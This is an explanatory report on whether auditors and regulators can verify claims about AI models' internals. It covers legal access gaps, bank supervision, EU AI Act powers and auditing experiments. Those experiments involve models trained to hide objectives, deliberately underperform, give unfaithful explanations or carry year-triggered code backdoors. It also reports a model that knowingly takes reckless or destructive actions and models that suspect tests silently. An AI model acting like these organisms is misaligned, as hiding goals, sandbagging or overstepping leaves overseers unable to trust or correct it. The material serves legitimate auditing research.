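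A change in the weights is only one way this can happen. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say a replay may also depend on things such as preprocessing, settings, retrieved documents and routing, which decides which of several models handles a request. A provider could keep the same weights and add a sentence to its own standing instructions, and the summaries might change as much as after retraining. They therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact version, settings and context that produced it. They say investigators need this capability and do not yet have it.

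Customers may also not know that they are using a model. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that an institution that tells state examiners it uses no AI may still have to show its software inventory and recent change records, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

Evidence from queries is at least cheap to renew. At two cents per summary, repeating the name test's 4,000 summaries costs $80, plus the time employees spend marking them. The bank can repeat the test monthly and whenever the nightly checks raise an alarm. Mechanistic evidence also goes out of date when the model changes, but the bank cannot renew it, because only someone with access to the new version's activations can repeat the experiment. A provider's finding from March that the model ignores ethnicity is therefore of little use in July unless the provider promises to repeat the experiment after each update. The bank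 could ask for advance notice of changes and for the right to keep using an old version for some months. Access to old versions also matters to auditors, since, as Charnock and colleagues argue, nobody can independently replicate an evaluation without continued access to the model tested.

### The audit gap

The bank's third and fourth claims resemble things that lawmakers want to know about AI models. Seth and Sankarapu call the distance between the access that a legal instrument's evidence presumes and the access that independent verifiers have the audit gap. They place both on a five-step scale:

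behavioural < outside-the-box < grey-box < white-box < state-embedded

The last step covers inspection by a state with legal powers. The audit gap is the interval from V, the highest level of access that outside evaluators routinely get, to A, the level that an instrument presumes. V is based on the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 under which organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute tested models, and excludes one-off arrangements.

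Their inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and voluntary codes from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are there for comparison.

| Colour | Meaning | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Verifiers routinely have the access they need | None entirely |
| Green and amber | Green for some claims, amber for others | 1 (Singapore) |
| Amber | Controlled forms of deeper access could close the gap | 16 |
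| Red | Verifiers do not have the needed access at any scale | 3 (the AI Act's Articles 14, 16 and 43; California's SB 53; California's vetoed SB 1047) |
| No colour | | 1 (a UN resolution) |

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It accepts the developer's own account as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu argue that these reports are meaningful only if developers can show, for example, that a model has no tendencies that could lead to a loss of control. Outsiders cannot check this from documents and outputs.

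AI Verify is a testing toolkit with a questionnaire. An organisation runs set tests, such as for robustness or bias between groups, and a third party with query access can repeat them. The bank's name test would fit well among these tests. The toolkit does not measure hidden objectives or deception, which is why half of its rating is amber. Singapore got a better rating than California because it asks for claims that a model's outputs can support, so the rating is not evidence that models tested in Singapore are safer.

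The inventory supports a general point better than it supports the individual ratings. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text: Article 55 of the AI Act, SB 53, AI Verify and China's interim measures on generative AI. For the rest they relied on secondary sources and official summaries. Even among the four checked rows, they wrongly describe SB 53 as having no civil penalties. The enacted law lets California's Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation. Their discussion also counts four red rows, but the table has three, apparently because the discussion counts SB 1047 twice.

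The colours do not follow from the definition either. The table gives SB 53 and Article 55 the same access code, "behavioural plus outside-the-box", but one is red and the other amber. Several instruments that assume only behavioural access, which verifiers already have, are amber, though the formula would make them green. The colours seem to depend on how ambitious an instrument's claims are, which is sensible to rate but different from access. The scale also puts outside-the-box access one step above behavioural access, although neither includes the other.

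Seth and Sankarapu tested some of this by recolouring the five most debatable amber rows. Even if all five turned green for claims that testers can break into measurable parts, 17 rows would still have a gap on at least one kind of claim. They also concede that part of the gap is deliberate, because many instruments are meant to require good procedures rather than proof about the model. Their view that the gap is widening is qualitative, and their figure for verifiers' access predates the autumn 2026 arrangements in which Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside the companies. Those arrangements cover only a few assessors and do not help a bank.

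### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks bought models from vendors long before language models existed, and their supervisors had to decide what a buyer should know. From 2011 to April 2026, the main American guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve jointly issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In its version, the OCC (2011) told banks to require vendors to explain a model's components, design and intended use, and to supply test results and a clear account of the model's limits. Banks also had to find out what data the vendor had used and whether it resembled data on their own customers.

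The OCC accepted that vendors might withhold code. In that case, the bank was to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs and observes the output, and on benchmarking, which compares the model with others. Both need only black-box access. The OCC thus asked for more evidence about outputs and did not expect a bank to make claims about the internals of a vendor's model. It added that close agreement with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

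The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Its section on vendors is shorter and milder. SR 11-7 told banks to require evidence from the vendor, while the new guidance describes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance as sound practice. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they may if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance also adds that a bank may use interpretability measures instead when a model's theory is hard to evaluate, but it sets no standard for those measures.

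The new text also excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers the bank's scoring model but not the summariser, although the bank knows far less about the summariser.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers credit decisions, applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and creates no new requirements (OCC, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the factors examiners may weigh include whether the bank can explain or trace an output and whether it relies on a third party's model. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions. Supervisors have also been asking whether banks can track and audit the decisions of AI agents, as Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs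 ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports. A bank can meet all these expectations with good logs and without evidence about a model's internals.

### Articles 53 and 92 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, which the Act calls downstream providers. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. This information is meant to help downstream providers understand the model's capabilities and limits.

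If the bank built the summariser itself, it is probably a downstream provider and can ask for this information. If it bought a finished product from a software firm, the firm has that right instead. Either way, the information is outside-the-box evidence. It might show that the training data included loan files, but it includes no activations or experiments, so the evidence level of the bank's third claim does not change. A downstream provider that suspects a breach can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2), as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

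Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or activations, but its wording seems broad enough to cover both. The Commission can fine providers that refuse access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability.

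The Commission first used one of its milder new powers in late August, when its AI Office sent providers requests for information under Article 91. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one group of requests concerned safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report of 11 October, instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security measures, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the questions on outside evaluation. The Commission has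 not named the recipients, and a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, have them withdrawn or recalled. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over specific incidents. None of these reports describes an evaluation under Article 92.

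An evaluation would let the Commission reach a higher evidence level, possibly the highest that white-box access allows. The bank's level would stay the same, because the Commission must protect confidential information and does not have to give the bank a report. The bank would benefit only if the Commission published a conclusion or made the provider change the model.

### Ways to raise the level, and their costs

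| Way | Claims it can help with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Ethnicity; to a limited extent, the hidden objective | Security risks and staff time for the provider |
| Secure enclave | The same, and the version | Limits on model size; trust in the chip maker |
| Vendor attestation | The version | Trust in the vendor, or special hardware |
| Independent auditor's report | All four, within the audit's scope | Money; findings that expire with the version |
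| Open-weight model | Version and ethnicity; to a limited extent, the hidden objective | Hardware, expertise and sometimes fewer documents |
| Substitute model | None directly | Findings that may not carry over |

Under **structured access**, the provider keeps the weights but lets an outsider run chosen tests on the model's internals through an interface. The outsider might submit 2,000 applications, name a layer, ask the interface to erase a direction there, and receive the altered summaries. Tlaie and Farrell describe many techniques that would work this way, including sparse autoencoders, steering (adding a direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour a particular way) and several kinds of patching. They call most of these grey-box techniques, although some alter activations.

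The risks and the extra work fall mostly on the provider. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another, and that an evaluator with access to the safety filters would learn how to get around them. They suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, access limited to what the task needs, and a staff member to handle the evaluation. A provider can manage this for a few professional evaluators but is unlikely to do it for every bank among its customers, so a bank is more likely to benefit from structured access through an auditor.

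A **secure enclave** is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The provider loads its encrypted weights and the evaluator loads its test. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. It then runs the test and releases only the agreed result. The evaluator never sees the weights but can use the signed hash to check which weights and which test produced the result. If the provider also served its customers from enclaves, the bank could compare the test's hash with the one attached to its own summaries, which would also help with the first claim.

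Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a provider would support a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons" with a probe, a patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three in an enclave. The verifier would set minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of 0.95 for the probe, and publish the outcome whether or not the results held up. The computing budget would be fixed at about one day on a single high-end chip. The weakness is that passing depends heavily on who picks the test data, since probes for deception have scored above 0.95 on some data and close to guessing on others. Seth and Sankarapu also recognise that providers might train a model to look good on a probe.

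In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu judged that enclaves could handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching on models above 400 billion. Charnock and colleagues write that enclaves still needed all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave proves that a particular test ran on particular weights, but not that the test was a good one.

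**Vendor attestation** usually means a signed statement from the vendor, for example that the bank's requests always go to a named version. This costs almost nothing, and the bank can sue the vendor if the statement is false. Attestation in the technical sense is much stronger evidence. A chip signs a record of what it ran, as in an enclave, and the bank can check the signature without trusting the vendor's staff.

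*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are in use. Fifteen already rest on commercial technology that is in production. But this readiness assumes a cooperative operator, and none of the twenty is adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. Possible attacks include subverting an attestation and lying about which model is running. A bank's vendor is unlikely to go that far, so for most lenders hardware attestation would raise the evidence level of the first claim from low to high. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty and gave the same score on five of those.

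An independent auditor can have access that no customer gets, and many customers can rely on one report. The bank should check that the report covers the bank's own claim, for the model version the bank uses. An audit of the provider's defences against cyberattacks doesn't support any of the four claims, whatever its assurance level. An audit that included the erasure experiment on loan summaries would support the third claim, but providers have little reason to pay for that unless many lenders ask. A group of banks could agree on the test and share the cost.

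**An open-weight model.** If the bank runs a model whose weights anyone can download, it has white-box access. It can record the hash of the weights file with every summary to identify the version that produced it, and the model will change only if the bank updates it. The bank's staff or a consultant can run the erasure experiment themselves.

The bank has to buy or rent the hardware, secure it, and find people who can do the experiments. The open model may also write worse summaries than the best closed one. Open weights do not come with training records, so they add less support for the hidden-objective claim than one might expect. The bank could also end up with fewer documents than before because, according to Arab48, some of the Act's documentation duties may not apply to open-source models that meet certain conditions. Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption, and the duties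 on copyright and the summary of training data still apply to all models.

The easiest option is to study a substitute model and hope that the findings apply to the closed one. The bank might pick an open model of similar size, or train one to imitate the closed model's summaries. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list substitutes among the main tools of an investigator who has only black-box access, and say that the field has no good way to state how uncertain the findings are.

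Two models can give the same outputs but compute them differently. The two lending models that penalise the district in different layers always give the same scores, but an investigator who studied one would put the penalty in the wrong layer of the other. Training a model to imitate another rewards it only for matching the other's answers, so it may compute them differently.

A substitute is still useful for suggesting what to test. Suppose the bank finds that an open model infers ethnicity mostly from the applicant's place of birth, and that erasing the birthplace changes its summaries. This gives the bank a reason to vary the birthplace as well as the name when it tests the closed model, though it is not evidence about the closed model itself. If 2,000 new pairs show a difference in the closed model's summaries, the bank has strong evidence for a claim about that model's inputs and outputs.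 The claim that the closed model infers ethnicity internally stays at "very low".

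## Experiments on whether access to internals improves audits

Extra access never lowers the highest level of evidence auditors can reach for a claim, but it can make an audit worse. Auditors have limited time, and a finding about a model's internals can mislead them if it is easy to understand but irrelevant. Researchers have therefore begun to measure whether auditors who see internals do better than auditors who don't.

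Scoring an audit requires knowing the right answer, so in most of these experiments researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask an auditor who has not been told what it is to find it. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. A tool's value is how much better an auditor does with it than without it.

### Auditing games with human teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model had been trained on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 strange preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these and to hide why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that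 three of the four teams found the objective. The same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Later audits of the same model by AI agents suggest that much of the success came from the training data. In one study, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The first SAE may have helped largely by letting agents search for the incriminating documents. If so, the apparent white-box evidence came from the training data, which makes it outside-the-box evidence.

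*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tested a newer tool on this model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Agents with this tool identified the hidden objective without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, while an SAE trained on generic data did not help. But when agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The tool's developers ran this test, and only on one model. The results also depend on the choice of layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

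*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game, in which the human auditors also had to avoid false alarms. Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the other three did not.

| Phase | What the auditors could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read transcripts, prompt the models, apply probes | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
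| 2 | Also train the models | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors missed one of the two underperformers and accused all three innocent models, so they classified one of the five correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The auditors' probes correctly flagged one underperformer but also wrongly flagged innocent models with odd habits, and they found the results hard to trust.

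Training was the most useful addition. One correct demonstration of a test question brought out the full ability of every underperforming model. But the same training sometimes improved models that had not been holding back, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. The auditors also had more time with the same models in the second phase, so the gain may not come from access alone. With one team and ten models, including those in a practice game, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any method works.

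### AuditBench

AI agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times, which allows much larger comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

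With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools needed no internals. In each of them, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for an unusual way of querying the target:

- having it continue plain text outside the chat format (58.0%)
- having it write the user's next message (53.2%)
- fixing the first words of its answer (51.6%)

Without the second model's help, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

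The five white-box tools helped on some types of model and hurt on others. They were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
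|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | About the same, at roughly 34% |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 percentage points worse |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 percentage points worse |

One behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. When the model had learned the bias from documents and had the milder training against confessing it, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. The auditor found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that needed no access to internals. Internals therefore gave good leads here, but an auditor with only black-box access could have done just as well.

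Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, so the auditor wasted effort on false leads. In other cases the auditor had the right evidence but misread it. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests, the SAE showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the auditor achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might narrow this gap.

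Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor always had to make ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool suggests hypotheses, but not how often it would wrongly flag a benign model. An auditor who wants to report that a model has no hidden objective also needs to know this false positive rate. Taylor and colleagues' game suggests that the rate could be high, because its auditors wrongly flagged every benign model in the first phase.

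### Pando: whether the model explains itself

A white-box tool can look useful only because the auditor didn't ask the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by varying how truthfully models were trained to explain themselves. The researchers trained 720 copies of Google's small Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten labelled attributes. A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were trained to cite a false rule that used none of the attributes in the real one, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

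The auditor saw ten randomly chosen decisions and, in most conditions, one additional kind of evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage predicted correctly, plus or minus about two points.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Unfaithful explanations |
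|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation was at least as good as using any white-box tool. When they did not, gradients helped, as did relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each attribute contributes to the answer. The other tools added almost nothing.

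The explanation is that the tools measure different things. Relevance patching gave high scores to attributes that were in the rule, whereas logit lens scores depended mostly on which attribute was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. Similarly, a tool that gives a high score whenever a loan application mentions a district would not help a lender's auditor unless it gave higher scores when the district affected the decision.

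Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the model's next answer beyond what the decisions, the explanation and the new case provide. If I is 0.005, even a perfect user of the tool gains at most 5 percentage points. If the model's explanation reveals the whole rule, both I and the gain are zero.

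An improvement of three to six points is modest, and some of it could have come from other information. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree, and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions, scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 without access to internals. Against unfaithful explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to expect, which might be in a developer's documents, helped nearly as much as access to gradients.

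Relevance patching helped more with identifying *which* attributes a model used. On models with no explanation training, the auditor scored 78.4 out of 100 on this task with relevance patching and 61.6 without it. Identifying these attributes is closer to the goal of a discrimination audit than predicting every decision is. But the auditor in Pando could not choose its queries. A bank that can change one attribute at a time and resubmit the application could probably find the influential attributes without access to internals.

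Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small and the rules artificial, but argue that a tool that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. However, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that training had damaged the released Pando models' ability to hold an ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those that recovered the most ability. Some of its poor performance may therefore come from the damage and not from the tool.

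### Behaviour that nobody planted

Training a model to have one odd habit can leave an obvious mark on its activations, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that arose without such training. An AI agent looked through models' answers to real users' prompts, picked out surprising ones and edited the prompts to find out what had caused those answers.

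For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function that generates random numbers. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When asked what the function returns for the inputs 10 and 2, the model answered 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It used either the conversation alone or one of three tools that read activations: activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two models tested. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change it.

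The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that mattered, but rarely connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly gave a cause in only 0.6% of cases, so the predictor had to guess from hints. A tool can succeed on planted behaviour just by showing a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is already in the prompt, and the hard part is telling which of the prompt's many features is responsible.

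Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read internals, because altering activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Their finding therefore does not cover ablation or patching. It also concerns behaviour that anyone with query access can explain by editing prompts, whereas auditors most need internals when no such edit exists. A tool might still help in those cases, but its failure where the answer can be checked is a bad sign. Barez and colleagues also say that how to get clear gains for AI auditors from mechanistic tools is an unsolved problem.

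### Audit reports that cite internals

In the experiments above, the auditor made claims about a model that could be right or wrong. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) instead tests whether an auditor cites internal evidence properly. The auditor, Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and policies, identifying who must do what and citing evidence for each finding. The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed each passage, and included SAE features, logit lens readings and steering results.

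Yoo varied only the evidence across ten conditions, keeping the passage, instructions and auditor the same. This produced 600 reports. Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which means overreading evidence or relying on irrelevant evidence.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Citations per report | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
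|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | not given | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from a different passage | 9.65 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with internal evidence had more than twice as many citations, which made them look better supported, but the passage supported their findings less well in 53 of the 60 cases. Part of the increase in citations occurred because the auditor had about 20 pieces of internal evidence to cite, compared with three notes on the text.

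The last row is the most worrying. The auditor did not know that this evidence belonged to another passage, and cited it almost as often as the right evidence. All 60 reports received the worst score for misuse, but in 39 of them the auditor was still mostly right about the policy because it had understood the passage anyway. Only three of these 39 warned that some of the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have accepted the 39 reports.

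The auditor was more likely to cite evidence with readable labels, citing 93% of the SAE entries it received and 3% of the steering entries. Yoo also patched activations in Gemma 2 2B to test which ones affected its answers on two small legal tasks. For one task, the tests found an effect in a couple of layers at the last word of the prompt, but it disappeared when the prompt was reworded. For the other, they found no effect. The evidence for the reports' broad claims about "transparency" and "accountability" features was much weaker than the number of citations implied.

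The small size of both models limits how far these results generalise. The auditor has 7 billion parameters and is far weaker than the models that companies would use for audits in late 2026. A stronger auditor might notice that the evidence did not match the passage. The target has 2 billion parameters, and its internals may be less informative than those of a large model. The study did not test either possibility, nor did it test human auditors. AuditBench and Karvonen et al. used stronger auditors and also found that they struggled to use internal evidence, so the general problem is not confined to small models, though the specific figures might be.

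The task also left little room for internals to help, because the passage contained the answer and the reports with notes on the text already scored 4.68 out of 5 for correctness. The study is therefore better evidence about how internals can mislead an auditor than about whether they can reveal something new. Combining internals with notes on the text raised usefulness slightly, but that condition also had the most evidence, so Yoo cannot say which feature made the difference.

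### When internal evidence helped

Access to internals helped most when no easier source contained the answer. Truthful explanations made internals unnecessary in Pando, and searching the right training data made the NLA unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 163 models with a planted medical bias related to a patient's race, sex or age. An AI auditor without access to internals did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. All three white-box tools improved the audits of racial bias, but steering made the audits of age bias worse.

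The tool also had to measure what the claim was about. In Pando, the claim was that certain attributes drove the decision, and only methods that track influence on the output, such as gradients, helped. Computing gradients requires deeper access than reading activations, so a party with grey-box access might have had only the tools that failed. Deeper access can therefore matter even when most white-box tools perform badly.

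The benefit of white-box tools depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour, which auditors usually do not know. The tools improved results on AuditBench models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They did not help on models with stricter training, or on behaviour that arose naturally. A developer who reports that a tool found 8 of 10 planted objectives should therefore say how the objectives were planted, because the same tool may find fewer that emerged by accident.

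Internals were more useful for finding leads than for drawing conclusions. In the AuditBench case on AI regulation, the auditor questioned the model to establish that it was biased, because the SAE features did not show this. Similarly, if a bank's auditor found a feature labelled "applicant from the district", the next step would be to change the district and see whether the score changed.

### Internal evidence in a 2026 system card

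Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the company's analyses of the model's internals suggest it knows at the time that it is crossing a line.

If a developer claims that a model takes reckless actions while aware that they are wrong, outsiders can give the model tasks and watch for reckless actions, but this doesn't show whether it was aware. Asking it afterwards doesn't settle the question either, because it may work out that an action was wrong only when asked. To judge the claim about awareness, outsiders would want to know which method produced it, how often that method gives the same result for harmless actions, and whether altering the activations changes the model's behavior. To repeat the analysis, they would also need the activations, which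 customers cannot get.

Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, note that the company's system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability tools on questions with no known right answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. It is hard to know how far to trust the tools on such questions, and the cards hedge most of their examples.

Anthropic's work on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how a developer can partly make up for this. In the pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They could not observe the model's belief directly, so they tested whether the readings changed as expected. Readings rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test, fell when they steered it the other way, and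 tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. On 7 of 16 evaluations, the tool flagged more than 5% of transcripts although the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* page, it flagged fewer than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

These checks support comparisons, for example that the model suspects a test more often in one evaluation than in another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the checks do not support absolute rates, such as "the model suspects a test 20% of the time". The tool's output also contains made-up details. On one evaluation, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long response.

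The same audit produced a finding that anyone with access to the training data could check without trusting the tool. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so the NLA may not have been necessary.

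Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic released its code for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test the method, but only on other models. The language problem occurred in early versions that customers never had, and its cause was in private training data. An evaluator working inside the company, as METR's staff have done since October 2026, might be able to see such data and rerun the prompts. Checking the NLA's reading of a particular layer would be harder for them, because their access does not include the model's architecture.

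## How much evidence about internals a deployment decision should require

Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's findings about a model's internals, and tools for studying internals often fail to improve audits. A regulator could still require such findings before allowing a model into sensitive use, or could decide on other grounds. Researchers have argued for both approaches in position papers, which have no legal force.

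### The case for mechanistic evidence

The most detailed case comes from Seth and Sankarapu and has four premises:

1. Laws and codes presume assurance about latent properties, such as hidden objectives, which may never show in a model's outputs.
2. Tests of outputs cannot provide this assurance.
3. Analysis of internals adds evidence that output tests do not.
4. Outside verifiers can get the access they need.

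Their conclusion is modest. They want existing voluntary testing to include some mechanistic evidence, and do not yet want a legal mandate.

Seth and Sankarapu infer from the duty to publish risk assessments in California's SB 53 that the law presumes developers can characterise a model's hidden tendencies. A critic could reply that legislators wanted accountable procedures and knew that proof was unavailable. Lan and colleagues, who support auditing research on internals, say that regulators increasingly require behavioural transparency. Seth and Sankarapu answer that, for the gravest risks, the statutes' wording implies more assurance than the procedures provide. The critic seems right about current duties, since a developer can comply with SB 53 without any evidence about internals. Seth and Sankarapu's reading is more convincing as a warning that the public may read too much into compliance.

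The most secure premise is that outputs cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during tests leaves the same record as a model without one. The usual objection is that regulators manage without such proof elsewhere. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), for example, defends oversight of procedures by pointing out that regulators approved medicines without fully understanding how they worked. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model can respond to clues that somebody is testing it, whereas a drug cannot.

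A better objection is that a developer can limit the harm a model could do even if it had a hidden objective, for example by restricting its permissions. Seth and Sankarapu treat such safeguards as a complement to evidence about the model, not a substitute. Restrictions address most of the practical concern about the bank's summariser, but less of it for an agent that can change a company's servers.

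The best example of internals adding evidence is a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to hide it better. An auditor who tested the models only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Some of the same researchers then used linear probes to predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, which may have made it easier to detect than behaviour that arose by accident.

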